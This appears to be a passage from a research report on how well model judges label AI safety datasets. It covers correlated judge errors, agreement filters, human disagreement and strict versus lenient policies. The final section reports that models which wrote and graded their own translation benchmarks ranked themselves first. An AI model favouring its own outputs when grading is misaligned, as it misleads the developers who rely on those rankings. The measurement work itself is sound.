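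If the filter discards only a small part of the data, a single sample may contain too few discarded items to be useful. The auditor can instead sample the two groups separately and weight the results by each group's share of the data. With 50 retained and 50 discarded pairs from PADMÉ, a simple average would put the accuracy before filtering at about 66%. Weighting the groups by their shares, 69% and 31%, gives the correct 73%. In the chemistry audit, people agreed with the model judge on 85.7% of 112 records, but those include every record on which the two graders disagreed, so this figure doesn't describe the whole dataset either.

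*Who Judges the Judges?* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used a tiered version of this design for 37,660 chatbot responses to risky Chinese prompts. Three models labelled each response as safe, unsafe or disputed. Three experts then reviewed a random 20% of the unanimous cases, 40% of the two-to-one splits and 80% of the three-way splits, at first without seeing each other's decisions, and their labels replaced the models'. Concentrating on splits makes sense for repairing labels, because experts are likely to correct more labels per hour that way. The unanimous tier matters most for finding stable errors, since 80% of its labels come from the models alone. The share of reviewed unanimous labels that the experts overturned is the best available estimate of the error rate among the unanimous labels they did not review.

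People who see the model's label first tend to adopt it. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) had crowdworkers assign themes to 200 quotes from conversations about COVID-19 and vaccination, with five people per quote. Some saw suggestions from GPT-4 and others did not. Without suggestions, the majority of annotators chose 40% of the themes that GPT-4 had picked. With suggestions, the majority chose 81% to 87%, and telling annotators that the suggestions came from an AI did not prevent the increase.

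Schroeder and colleagues then used each set of human labels to grade the same GPT-4 answers. GPT-4's average F1, a score from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed and wrongly added labels, was 0.47 against the independent labels and 0.79 against the assisted ones. Experts might resist suggestions better than crowdworkers. The task was also highly subjective, but so are many safety labels. An audit in which people only approve or reject the model's label could show a similar improvement that doesn't exist.

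The sample also has to be large enough for the decision. If about 15% of the retained labels are wrong, the margin of error is seven percentage points with 100 items and three with 500. Several people should label each item independently and be able to mark it as having no clear answer. *AURA-Eval* (2026), a test of how safely AI agents act, used three annotators per item who did not see the model judges' labels. They were unanimous on 165 of the 243 items kept after this check. The researchers dropped eight others, four of them because the scenario contained no clear request from the user, and then removed other scenarios with the same fault from the benchmark.

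Reading the errors that a human check finds can be more useful than counting them. The pipeline for *X-Coder* (2026), a set of model-written programming tasks, chose each test's expected output by vote and then verified the solutions. A human audit of 150 retained tasks still found wrong test outputs in 12.7% of them. Almost all of these tasks lacked a description of the input and output format, which left the expected output empty. The developers added a simple rule that rejects such tasks.

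## Nine models voting on the same items

Repeating one model's judgment cannot expose an error that the model makes every time, so a developer might require several different models to agree. The reasoning is that models from different companies should make different mistakes. PADMÉ gave this idea little support, since its second judge caught only two of the 18 wrong labels that the first had missed, but two judges are a very small panel. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models. Their task was textual inference, or deciding what follows from a sentence, which is unrelated to safety but had the advantage that 100 people had labelled every item.

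### Condorcet's jury theorem

The mathematical case for panels goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet's jury theorem, published in 1785. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* gives a modern version for a choice between two options, one of them correct. If every voter has the same probability of being right, that probability is above one half, and whether each voter is right is statistically independent of whether the others are, then the probability that the majority is right rises with the (odd) number of voters and approaches 1.

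Suppose each voter is right 68% of the time. A majority of three is then right 76% of the time, and a majority of nine 87%. All nine are right together in only 3% of votes and wrong together in about one in 28,000, so unanimous votes are rare but right 99.9% of the time.

Independence is a strong assumption. Jurors who never speak to each other can still make the same mistake if they hear the same lying witness. Language models have many shared sources of error, including overlapping training data, similar training methods and the wording of the item itself.

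Looking at each set of circumstances separately could rescue the independence premise. Given the lying witness, the jurors' remaining errors may well be independent, but each juror is also more likely to be wrong than right. This violates the other premise, so adding jurors makes the verdict worse. Similarly, if nine models each had an independent 30% chance of labelling the gym request correctly, the majority would be right only about 10% of the time.

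### Nine judges and about two votes

Kohli's panel had nine models from seven families: GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, Llama 4 Maverick and Llama 4 Scout, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Qwen3-32B, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Each model labelled whether a premise implies a hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. The reference label for each item was the most common of its 100 human labels. On MNLI, the main dataset of 1,000 items, the individual models were wrong on 28% to 36% of items.

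Kohli measured how much the judges' errors overlap by marking each judge's answer to an item 1 if it was wrong and 0 otherwise, then calculating the correlation between each pair of judges. A correlation of 1 means two judges err on exactly the same items, and 0 means their errors overlap no more than chance would produce. The average over the 36 pairs was 0.391.

The effective number of votes converts this correlation into a number of independent judges. If *k* judges have equally variable errors and every pair has correlation *r*, the variance of their average error is (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)/*k* times the variance of one judge's error. For *n* independent judges, it is 1/*n* times. Setting the two equal gives

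effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

For nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, the formula gives 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18 votes. As *k* grows, the result approaches 1/*r*, so even unlimited judges with this correlation would be worth only 2.56 votes. The formula comes from survey sampling and describes averages. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) points out that it gives an exact variance ratio only when the judges' errors are equally variable, and that it does not directly give the accuracy of a vote.

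The same formula applies to repeated runs of one model. If the errors of five runs had a correlation of 0.9, the runs would count as 5 / (1 + 4 × 0.9), or about 1.1 independent votes, and fifty runs would count as hardly more. The 0.9 is hypothetical, but *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) found strong correlation in every setting it examined, with seven open models and 250 items. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) reports results for GPT-4.1 on graduate-level science questions with four possible answers. In 77% of the results, the model gave the same answer in at least 40 of 50 runs, and 48% of those answers were wrong.

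Kohli repeated the panel test on three more datasets of 1,000 items. SNLI is a second inference dataset. In AlphaNLI, judges choose the more plausible of two hypotheses, and in RewardBench they choose the better of two answers. The last column gives the accuracy Kohli's simulation predicts for judges with the same individual error patterns but independent votes.

| Dataset | Error correlation | Effective votes | Panel's majority vote | Best single judge | Independent judges (predicted) |
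|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 0.391 | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 0.354 | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 0.328 | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 0.440 | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

The panel never clearly beat its best member. That comparison is a little unfair, because a developer needs human labels to find out which member is best. The panel also fell 7 to 22 points short of independent judges, a comparison that doesn't depend on knowing the best member.

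Rewording the prompts, reversing the order of labels or raising the temperature made little difference, and the nine judges on MNLI were still worth between 2.15 and 2.18 votes. Asking them to reason step by step lowered the figure to 1.94 and the panel's accuracy to 69.2%.

People make correlated errors on these items too. Kohli simulated human panels by drawing ten of the 100 human labels for each item, on the three datasets that had them. These panels were worth only 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes, about twice as many as the nine models were worth.

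Other panels have been worth more than two effective votes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 among ten judges, making them worth about 3.5 votes. A panel with few effective votes can still be useful. In *SynthAVE*, the dataset of product information, 21 combinations of model and prompt were worth about 2.6 votes, but the panel beat every individual judge.

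### What unanimity was worth

Kohli's closest equivalent to an agreement filter is the split between unanimous and other items on MNLI.

| Items | Number | Majority label correct | Majority label wrong | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All nine judges agree | 319 | 290 | 29 | 90.9% |
| At least one judge disagrees | 681 | 430 | 251 | 63.1% |
| All items | 1,000 | 720 | 280 | 72.0% |

A filter that kept only unanimous items would remove 90% of the wrong labels, but it would also discard 60% of the correct ones, leaving a third of the dataset. To end up with 1,000 items, a developer would have to write about 3,100 and pay for 28,000 judgments. One label in eleven would still be wrong, which is several hundred times the error rate of about 0.02% that the developer would expect if they assumed the judges were independent.

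Some of the improvement also comes from keeping easier items, because the models tended to agree where people agreed.

The yield could be even lower on safety material. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026), which tests a method for restoring safe behaviour to modified models, used a Qwen, a Llama and a Gemma model as judges on a mixture of tests. All three agreed on only 22.4% of items, and they agreed less often on open-ended safety and cybersecurity prompts than on multiple-choice questions. The study also accepted two-to-one majorities as labels. Requiring unanimity would have discarded more than three quarters of the data.

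Ambiguous items explain some of the judges' wrong labels in Kohli's study. On 51 items, all nine judges missed the human label, although they did not always choose the same wrong one. Of those 51, 36 were in the third of the dataset where people disagreed most, and on 22 the leading human label had less than half of the votes. On average, 35% of people had chosen the panel's answer. But ambiguity does not explain the judges' shared tendency to see a contradiction where people did not. This accounted for about half of these errors, even though "contradiction" was the human label for only 16.5% of the dataset. An equivalent tendency in safety labelling would be for every model to mark any mention of a weapon as unsafe.

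### Why reweighting the votes barely helped

A panel could give more weight to the votes of better judges. When Kohli weighted votes on MNLI based on each judge's accuracy, the panel's accuracy rose from 72.0% to 72.2%. The Dawid-Skene method, which estimates each judge's error rates from the pattern of votes without human labels, lowered it to 70.7%. That method assumes independent errors, so when judges make the same mistakes, it tends to count their agreement as evidence of skill.

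A third scheme chose weights to cancel the correlated errors. It reached 72.4% on MNLI and raised RewardBench from 92.7% to 94.1%, but it lowered AlphaNLI from 88.7% to 86.2%. Apart from this unstable scheme, no method closed more than 11% of the gap to independent judges on any dataset.

Giving each judge's vote a fixed weight can't help much. No weighting can produce the right label on the 51 items that every judge got wrong. For most of the other wrong labels, at least one judge was right, but it was not the same judge each time, and a judge's overall accuracy doesn't show when to trust it over the others. Weights make no difference to the labels a unanimity filter keeps, because all the votes on a retained item are the same.

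Removing judges worked about as well as reweighting them. For six of the nine judges, accuracy rose when Kohli dropped that judge alone. The largest gain, 1.3 points, came from dropping Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose errors closely matched those of Claude and GPT-4o.

### Different companies, similar mistakes

Choosing models from different companies makes their errors only slightly less correlated. In Kohli's panel, the average error correlation was about 0.44 for two models from the same family and 0.39 for two from different families. The three pairs with the most correlated errors each combined models from different companies, and the highest correlation was 0.60, between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

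Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) studied the same issue on a much larger scale in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one public leaderboard, 71 models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions with four options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with one third if they had picked wrong answers at random. On another leaderboard, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, two models that were both wrong chose the same answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random.

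Kim and colleagues estimated which features of a pair of models predict this agreement. On the larger leaderboard, a shared developer added 6.6 percentage points and a shared base architecture another 7.6. On the smaller one, a shared developer added only 2.2 points, while an increase of one standard deviation in either model's accuracy added about 5.5. On both leaderboards, more accurate models made more similar mistakes, even after allowing for their developers. Hossain and colleagues also found the strongest dependence among the most accurate judges they tested. Replacing a panel of weak judges with the best available ones will therefore reduce the total number of errors, but the whole panel will probably share a larger proportion of those that remain.

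In a choice between "safe" and "unsafe", two models that are both wrong always agree, so what matters is how often both are wrong. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the formula for false claims that both models accept as true. If the models wrongly accept a share *p* and a share *q* of false claims, and their errors have correlation *r*, then

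both wrong = p × q + r × √(p(1 − p)) × √(q(1 − q))

Suppose two models are each wrong on 20% of false claims. If their errors have a correlation of 0.36, both are wrong on 9.8% of those claims. Accuracy matters more than variety in this range, because lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces this figure to 8.2%, while halving each model's error rate at the original correlation reduces it to 4.2%.

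The measurements by Gorbett and colleagues are consistent with this. They tested 15 open models from five families, mainly with probes, which are small classifiers trained to read from a model's internal activity whether a claim is true. With one type of probe, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. Individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so a developer would do better to measure a particular pair than to rely on the models coming from different companies.

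A completely different kind of judge may not help either. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) compared two "decision models" with three language models, GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, on tasks such as grading essays and chatbot replies. A decision model returns a probability for each permitted answer and writes no text. For each decision model, they took the 84 most confident errors and looked at the language models' 252 verdicts on the same items.

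| Decision model | Language-model verdicts that repeated its error | Expected if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|
| Jev | 96.0% | 50.3% |
| Perplexity's Decider | 86.5% | 47.9% |

These errors matter most for an agreement filter, because a confidence filter would keep them and a second opinion would then confirm them. Not all of them are clear mistakes. Several people had rated the items behind 72 of Jev's 84 errors, and they disagreed with each other on 62 of those. The Decider's developers had also used a sibling of GPT-5.6 Luna to label some of the Decider's training data, which may explain part of the overlap. In the conditions Rao and Callison-Burch tested, no panel of judges was detectably more accurate than its best member.

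### The same correlation, opposite results

Even an accurate estimate of the correlation between pairs does not show how well a unanimity filter will work. In an invented example, two panels of three judges each label four items as "safe" or "unsafe":

| Item | Wrong judges in panel A | Wrong judges in panel B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | All three | None |
| 2 | Only the first | First and second |
| 3 | Only the second | First and third |
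| 4 | Only the third | Second and third |

In both panels, every judge is wrong on half the items, and both judges in every pair are wrong on one item in four, as expected if their errors were independent. The correlation between their errors is therefore zero, and each panel has three effective votes. Each panel is unanimous only on item 1, so the filter keeps only that item's label, which is wrong in panel A and correct in panel B.

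*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) proves the general point and shows that it matters in practice. Across 330 mathematics problems, 67 models from 21 providers all failed on the same 17, or 5.2%. A statistical model fitted to the correlations between pairs predicted that all of them would fail on 2.1%. With only 17 such problems, the ratio of observed to predicted shared failures is uncertain, but Chen's range of 1.7 to 3.4 rules out chance as the whole explanation. Every model seems to fail on some problems for a reason that comparing two models at a time does not reveal.

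An agreement filter could still remove any of the 17 on which the models gave different wrong answers, which cannot happen with two labels.

### Agreement with models and agreement with people

All of these studies need a reference answer to count errors. In *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers*, Nakayashiki and Watanabe (2026) chose a task that has no reference answer, deciding which sentences of a web page are worth highlighting. They used 2,523 sets of highlights that people had made for their own purposes on 120 pages, and asked 18 models to rank the sentences of each page by importance. They then measured how much two selections overlapped beyond what sentence position and length would predict.

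This excess overlap was 9.3 percentage points for a typical pair of models and 4.0 for two readers. The smallest models agreed with each other about as much as readers did, and the strongest agreed far more.

Nakayashiki and Watanabe tested and withdrew a claim from an earlier version of the paper, that more capable models come to agree with each other but not with people. Between the models of 2024 and those of 2026, excess overlap with readers rose from 1.3 to 3.7 points. Excess overlap between models rose from 5.6 to 17.8 points, which is only a slightly larger relative increase. Agreement with readers has little room left to grow, since even the consensus of six readers had an excess overlap of only 5.6 points with another reader's highlights, a level that agreement between models has already passed.

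The size of the gap depends partly on the method. The researchers used each model's top-ranked sentences but a random selection of the sentences each reader highlighted. When they applied the readers' method to GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 5, the gap between that pair and the readers fell from 16.3 to 8.2 points. The models also received a common instruction, while the readers received none. Annotators with a written safety policy would probably agree with each other more than these readers did.

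In a labelling pipeline, newer models may well give labels closer to what people would choose, but the agreement between two of these models increasingly overestimates how close the labels are.

### When a contradiction exposes a shared error

Gorbett and colleagues also found a way to detect some shared errors without human labels. They give each model two opposite claims in separate conversations, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is more than 72. Exactly one is true, so a model that accepts both must be wrong about one of them. If two models each accept both claims, they have made the same mistake, and this can be detected without knowing which claim is true.

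The check fails when a model accepts the false claim and rejects the true one, because its answers are then as consistent as those of a model that got both right. In an example from the paper, two models judge 100 pairs of claims and both accept the false claim in ten. In six of those ten, both also accept the true claim, so the contradiction is visible. In the other four, the shared error looks like ordinary agreement.

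How much the check catches depends on why the models err. With the models' own yes-or-no answers, it caught between 71% and 98% of shared errors, depending on the dataset. Much of this success came from the models' general tendency to say yes, which makes them contradict themselves when they are asked opposite questions. After Gorbett and colleagues corrected for that tendency, the check caught 30% to 78%. Models that give consistent answers to opposite questions leave fewer contradictions to find, however many errors they share.

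A safety pipeline could ask several models whether a request is safe and, in a separate conversation, whether it is unsafe. This would expose models that agree with whatever the question suggests, but it would not help with the gym request if every model called it safe and denied that it was unsafe. Gorbett and colleagues prove that no analysis of the answers alone can settle such a case, because the models would have given the same answers if the request really were safe.

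*JABER* (2026), a method for checking existing labels, tracks two explanations for agreement among judges: that the label is correct, and that the judges share a bias. Further votes from models with the same bias fit both explanations equally well.

The contradiction check also works only if exactly one of the two claims is true. That holds for numbers, but some requests are safe under one reasonable reading of a policy and unsafe under another. When a model answers yes to both questions about such a request, the reason may be the policy's ambiguity.

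## Safety items on which people disagree

An agreement filter can keep items that people dispute. The BabelSafe benchmark gives an idea of how many, because its developers asked ten people about each item in a sample of the finished dataset.

*BABELSAFE* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is based on 17 laws, draft laws and official guidelines on AI, covering 13 language settings. GPT-5 extracted safety rules from each document in its original language, and language models then wrote requests that broke or respected a particular rule. The requests are simple, refined or attack-enhanced. Refined requests hide the violation in a professional or bureaucratic inquiry with local detail, and attack-enhanced ones add text meant to fool a safety filter. The benchmark also contains responses to the refined requests, written to fall close to the line between following and breaking a rule.

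GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Qwen-3.5 Plus, Grok-4 and DeepSeek-V3.2 each read every item alongside its rule and labelled it "safe", "unsafe" or "ambiguous". Zhao and colleagues kept an item only if at least four of the five models labelled it "safe" or at least four labelled it "unsafe". They discarded the rest, including items that all five labelled "ambiguous".

For the human study, the researchers drew 20 items of each of the four types in each language setting, 1,040 in all. Ten speakers of the language judged whether each item broke its rule. On average, 81.6% of their judgments matched the dataset's label. Agreement was 88.1% for simple requests, 82.8% for refined requests, 82.8% for attack-enhanced requests, and 72.6% for responses.

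For responses, Zhao and colleagues also compared the label with the majority vote of the ten annotators, and the two matched on 82.7% of items. This figure differs from the average agreement with individual annotators because each item counts as either a match or a mismatch. If seven of ten annotators agree with a label, the item counts as 70% agreement in the individual average but as a full match with the majority. A five-to-five tie counts as 50% agreement in the individual average but as a mismatch with the majority.

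The majority vote matched the label on 215 of the 260 responses (82.7%). The other 45 include an unknown number of ties, so the majority contradicted the label on at most 17% of responses. The two published figures also imply that between 12% and 23% of the votes on the 215 matching responses went against the label, which the majority result alone doesn't show.

Some of the disagreement may come from carelessness, since the annotators needed no expertise and had to answer yes or no, without the "ambiguous" option that the models had. But people disagreed most on the items that the developers had written as borderline cases, a pattern that carelessness alone would not produce. At least four of five models had agreed on every one of these labels, yet people did not always find the items clear, as with the Aya Redteaming prompts that GPT-4o had passed as unambiguous.

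### Strict and lenient policies

People may disagree about an item because they draw the line between safe and unsafe in different places. In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) tested how model judges' decisions change when the policy moves that line. Most of their items came from ASSEBench, a collection of records showing what AI agents did during tasks. Each record has two human labels, one under a strict standard and one under a lenient one. Weng and colleagues call an item clear if its two labels match and ambiguous if they differ. About 10% of ASSEBench is ambiguous.

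They gave the judges a strict and a lenient version of one policy. For example, the strict version treats any sharing of user data as unsafe unless the user authorised that exact recipient. The lenient version treats sharing as unsafe only if there is clear evidence that the user did not authorise the recipient, or that the disclosure caused significant harm. In a separate test, they added irrelevant notes, such as a version number and a review date, to an otherwise unchanged policy. The table shows how often verdicts changed on 150 clear and 50 ambiguous items.

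| Judge | Strict to lenient, clear items | Strict to lenient, ambiguous items | Irrelevant notes, clear items | Irrelevant notes, ambiguous items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 58.7% | 70.0% | 9.3% | 14.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31.3% | 34.0% | 3.3% | 4.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 68.0% | 78.0% | 4.0% | 8.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 30.0% | 50.0% | 2.7% | 2.0% |

When the policy changed from strict to lenient, all but one of the changed verdicts went from "unsafe" to "safe", which Weng and colleagues take as evidence that the judges read the policy. That seems right, but the shift is surprisingly large. On clear items, the human label is by definition the same under both standards, yet the judges changed between 30% and 68% of their verdicts. With ASSEBench's natural mix of items, they would change 32% to 69% of verdicts, compared with 10% of labels for people. The judges may be overreacting,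 or the two policies may differ more than the standards the human annotators used. Judges were told to choose "unsafe" when in doubt under the strict policy and to lean towards "safe" under the lenient one.

Self-agreement does not measure how much a label depends on the policy's wording. When Weng and colleagues reran the judges with an identical prompt at temperature zero, pairs of verdicts differed only 0.7% to 6.8% of the time. Filtering by self-agreement would therefore keep nearly every item under either the strict or the lenient policy, but many items would have opposite labels in the two resulting datasets.

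The judges' instability also poorly predicted which items were ambiguous. Suppose 10% of a dataset's items are ambiguous, and a developer discards every item on which GPT-5.4-mini's verdict changes when the irrelevant notes appear. Only about 14% of the discarded items would be ambiguous, and 86% of the ambiguous items would remain in the dataset. Rewriting the policy without changing its meaning gave a similar result. For three of the judges, such rewrites changed 2.7% to 3.7% of verdicts on clear items and 3.3% to 4.0% on ambiguous ones, after Weng and colleagues subtracted the changes expected from reruns alone. Gemini 3 Flash had higher rates on both kinds of item, but many of its answers were unreadable and counted as changes.

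Weng and colleagues give an example of a verdict that was stable and apparently wrong. An agent correctly refused a clearly illegal request, but a judge labelled its behaviour unsafe in all three reruns. The verdict changed to "safe" when the researchers moved an irrelevant exception clause to the front of the policy. They present this change as a measurement failure, which it is, but a filter that relied on the reruns would have kept "unsafe", the worse label.

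### The same request in two contexts

A request may also lack the information that people need to judge it. *CASE-Bench* (Sun, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) tested this with requests that look harmful on their own. According to Stanford AIMS Lab's *CASE-Bench* page, the benchmark pairs each of 450 requests with one context intended to make it safe and another intended to make it unsafe, and about 21 annotators judged each of the 900 combinations. The contexts follow Contextual Integrity, a theory from privacy research that describes an exchange by who takes part and on what terms.

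Context had a substantial effect on people's judgments (p < 0.0001). A dataset that shows only the request cannot capture this effect. If one annotator imagines that the request came from a researcher and another imagines a criminal, they may label it differently even though they agree on what each person should be allowed to ask. A labelling model may label the request as if it came from the same kind of user every time. Its labels will then all match, and the filter will keep the item.

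The seven models on the AIMS Lab's page matched the human majority on 78% (GPT-4o) to 89% (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) of items. All seven date from 2024 or earlier, and newer models may do better. Sun and colleagues found notable mismatches in the safe contexts, especially for commercial models.

The safety rating of a response can also depend on what the evaluator knows about the user. In *Safe for Whom?*, evaluators rated financial and health advice from GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. For highly vulnerable users, the safety score for identical responses fell from 5 to 3 out of 7 when the evaluators knew the user's circumstances.

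### Whether split items belong in a benchmark

Many dataset developers think items on which people disagree make poor test questions. A benchmark usually gives a point for only one answer, so if half the annotators would choose the other, a model can lose the point for a defensible judgment. Such items also add noise to comparisons between models. The case for removing them is strongest when a benchmark is meant to test compliance with a specific rule, because an item tests compliance poorly if informed readers cannot classify it under that rule.

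Other researchers argue that the disagreement itself is worth measuring. Li, Mire and colleagues (2026), in *PluriHarms*, say that safety datasets contain too many extreme cases and too few of the borderline ones on which systems are most likely to fail. They had a model write versions of existing prompts at 11 levels of harm, then selected 150 prompts, aiming to take nearly two thirds from the middle three levels. One hundred people rated every prompt from 0 to 100 for harmfulness. They disagreed most about prompts from the middle of the range to fairly high levels of harm. One disputed prompt was a question about which objects the academic literature most often mentions in cases of self-harm.

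If this disagreement were only noise, it would not depend on who the raters are. Li and colleagues found that people with more experience of online toxicity gave higher harm ratings on average, while more educated, male and liberal raters gave lower ones. But raters' traits explained only 2.3% of the variation in ratings, or 6.9% when the analysis included combinations of traits, compared with 27.3% for features of the prompts. They point out that most of the variation lies between prompts, which limits how much traits could explain. The results support the claim that some disagreement is systematic, but they do not show that most of it is.

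How many items raters disagree on also depends on whom the developer recruits. *DICES Dataset* (2023), which collected many safety ratings of each chatbot conversation, reports much more disagreement in a diverse pool of raters and treats this as a challenge to the idea of a single "gold" label. A developer with a few similar annotators might see little disagreement and conclude that the items are clear.

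Experts cannot always resolve these disagreements. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI* (2026), board-certified psychiatrists did not reliably agree on whether chatbot responses were therapeutically appropriate.

Whether to remove a split item should depend on why people split. Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, distinguish three causes:

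- Annotators may misunderstand the task, for example by judging the user's request when the instructions ask about the response. The remedy is better training and quality control.
- The policy may be unclear. A ban on "offensive language" does not settle whether a teacher may quote such language. The remedy is to clarify the policy.
- Annotators may hold different values. This calls for a decision about whose views the benchmark should represent.

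Majority voting and deletion both treat all three causes of disagreement alike. Oesterling and colleagues add that unclear policies and conflicting values can be hard to separate, because clarifying a policy often means choosing between values. Even so, distinguishing the causes resolves much of the dispute. Labels that result from a misunderstanding can be corrected or removed without losing useful information about safety. But removing items because people's values differ narrows the benchmark to questions on which people already agree.

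### Human disagreement and model disagreement

Neither side of this dispute has much reason to defend an agreement filter, because it measures only whether the model's labels agree with each other. The filter keeps an item that people disagree about if the model gives it the same label every time, and drops an item that people agree on if the model's labels vary.

Suppose a developer has 1,000 requests. People agree on 800 of them and split on the other 200, with 60% answering "safe" and 40% "unsafe". The labelling model gives the same label on every run for 90% of the requests people agree on and 75% of those they split on.

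| Labelling model | People agree | People split | All requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimous (retained) | 720 | 150 | 870 |
| Not unanimous (discarded) | 80 | 50 | 130 |
| All requests | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |

In this invented example, the filter lowers the share of requests on which people disagree only from 20% to 17%, and 80 of the 130 requests it discards are ones on which people agree. The example still makes the filter look better than GPT-5.4-mini's results with the irrelevant notes do, where the verdict changed on 9% of clear items and 14% of ambiguous ones.

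Suppose the labelling model marks all 150 retained split requests "safe". Two tested models classify the other 720 requests correctly, but one calls the split requests safe and the other calls them unsafe. The benchmark gives the first model an accuracy of 100% and the second 83%, although 40% of people would agree with the second model on each split request.

If the developer removed all 200 split requests instead, and both models classified the remaining 800 correctly, each would score 100%. Neither model would lose points for a defensible judgment, but the benchmark would no longer show that one is stricter than the other, which a company choosing between them might well want to know.

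### Alternatives to deletion

Developers can keep the individual judgments and use them in scoring. The *CASE-Bench* repository from BriansIDP stores each annotator's verdict and the percentage who chose "safe". In the example above, a model could earn 0.6 points for answering "safe" on a split request and 0.4 for answering "unsafe". The two models would then score 93% and 90%, a gap of three points instead of 17. This scoring still favours the majority answer, but in proportion to the size of the majority.

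Estimating these percentages well requires many annotators. If 60% of people would call an item safe, the margin of error is about 30 percentage points with 10 annotators, 21 points with 21 annotators, and 10 points with 100. PluriHarms could use 100 raters per prompt partly because it has only 150 prompts. BabelSafe has about 51,000 items, so even ten annotators per item would require about half a million judgments. For a large dataset, researchers could collect label distributions for a random subset and report results on that subset separately.

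Adding a third label takes less work. Yang and colleagues published 465 of their 37,660 Chinese chatbot responses with the label "disputed" and left them out when calculating the share of unsafe responses. At least 365 of these came from two attack methods that encode the request or the answer, so the label may often mean that a response was hard to interpret rather than that people's values differed.

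Publishing the disputed items lets readers calculate how much leaving them out changes the results. For attacks that asked for an encoded answer, Yang and colleagues labelled 1,750 responses safe, 187 unsafe and 215 disputed. Without the disputed responses, 9.7% were unsafe. The figure would be 18.7% if all the disputed responses were unsafe and 8.7% if none were.

Adding the missing information to the item can prevent some disputes. CASE-Bench supplies the context, and BabelSafe gives annotators the rule. A benchmark could also include a request twice, once under a strict policy and once under a lenient one, and test whether a model's answer changes when it should. For the earlier gym request, the policy might specify whether helping to locate a person under a false identity is a violation. But even with the rule, more than a quarter of the BabelSafe annotators' judgments on responses differed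 from the labels. A written rule leaves room for interpretation, and if it is made more specific, the people writing it may disagree about what it should say.

Oesterling and colleagues infer why annotators disagree from their labels, because asking them for reasons is expensive and people often misreport how they made a decision. The method first marks which of 483 safety-related concepts, such as ammunition, appear in each text. For each annotator, it then fits a simple model that predicts "safe" unless certain concepts, or combinations of them, point to "unsafe". Comparing these models shows which concepts different annotators treat as unsafe.

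In tests, the method predicted labels from language models with more than 80% accuracy. Oesterling and colleagues also applied it to the human ratings in DICES and found systematic differences between demographic groups. The method needs each annotator's labels, so it cannot help if a developer publishes only the majority label or has already removed the items on which people disagreed.

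## Models tested on benchmarks they made themselves

When a benchmark has only two labels, a wrong label takes a point from every tested model that answers correctly and gives one to every model that makes the same mistake. The labelling model is the most likely to repeat its own mistakes, and developers often want to rank it alongside the others. Researchers can measure the effect of testing a model on its own labels by comparing its results on its own benchmark with its results on benchmarks made by other models or people.

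### Writing the test and grading the answers

A model that makes its own benchmark can raise its own score by writing items that suit it or by grading its own answers generously. *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves* (Xu, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) measured both effects for Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4. The main task was translation, and most of the results are for translation into English from Bemba, Aymara, Luo and Kurdish, which have relatively little training data.

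One experiment measured the effect of writing. One model wrote 200 texts in each language, all three models translated them, and MetricX-QE, a scoring program unrelated to any of the models, graded the translations. A second experiment measured the effect of grading by having one model grade translations of texts that people had written. In the full set-up, one model both wrote the texts and graded the translations.

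Xu and colleagues converted the grades to ranks, with 1 as the best. These are the average ranks in the full set-up:

| Translations by | Gemini's benchmark | GPT-4.1's benchmark | Claude's benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 1.222 | 1.509 | 1.457 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.525 | 1.222 | 1.506 |
| Claude | 1.564 | 1.782 | 1.123 |

Each model came first on the benchmark it made, so the winner would have depended on which model a developer chose to make the benchmark. Claude came last on the other two benchmarks.

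A model's bias is its rank on its own benchmark minus its average rank on the others, so a negative number means the model ranks better on its own benchmark. Claude's bias is 1.123 − (1.564 + 1.782)/2 = −0.550.

| Role of the model | Gemini | GPT-4.1 | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes the texts | −0.124 | −0.239 | −0.093 |
| Grades the translations | −0.302 | −0.443 | −0.303 |
| Does both | −0.261 | −0.294 | −0.550 |

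Xu and colleagues conclude that the two biases compound, because all three models favoured themselves more when they did both jobs than when they only wrote the texts. But for Gemini and GPT-4.1, grading alone produced a larger bias than both jobs together. The grading test used different texts, so the results are not directly comparable, and the study can't show how much each job contributes to the bias. It also measures each model's bias against the other two models' rankings, not against a known correct ranking. If Gemini and GPT-4.1 both underrate Claude's translations, Claude's bias is smaller than the study's estimate.

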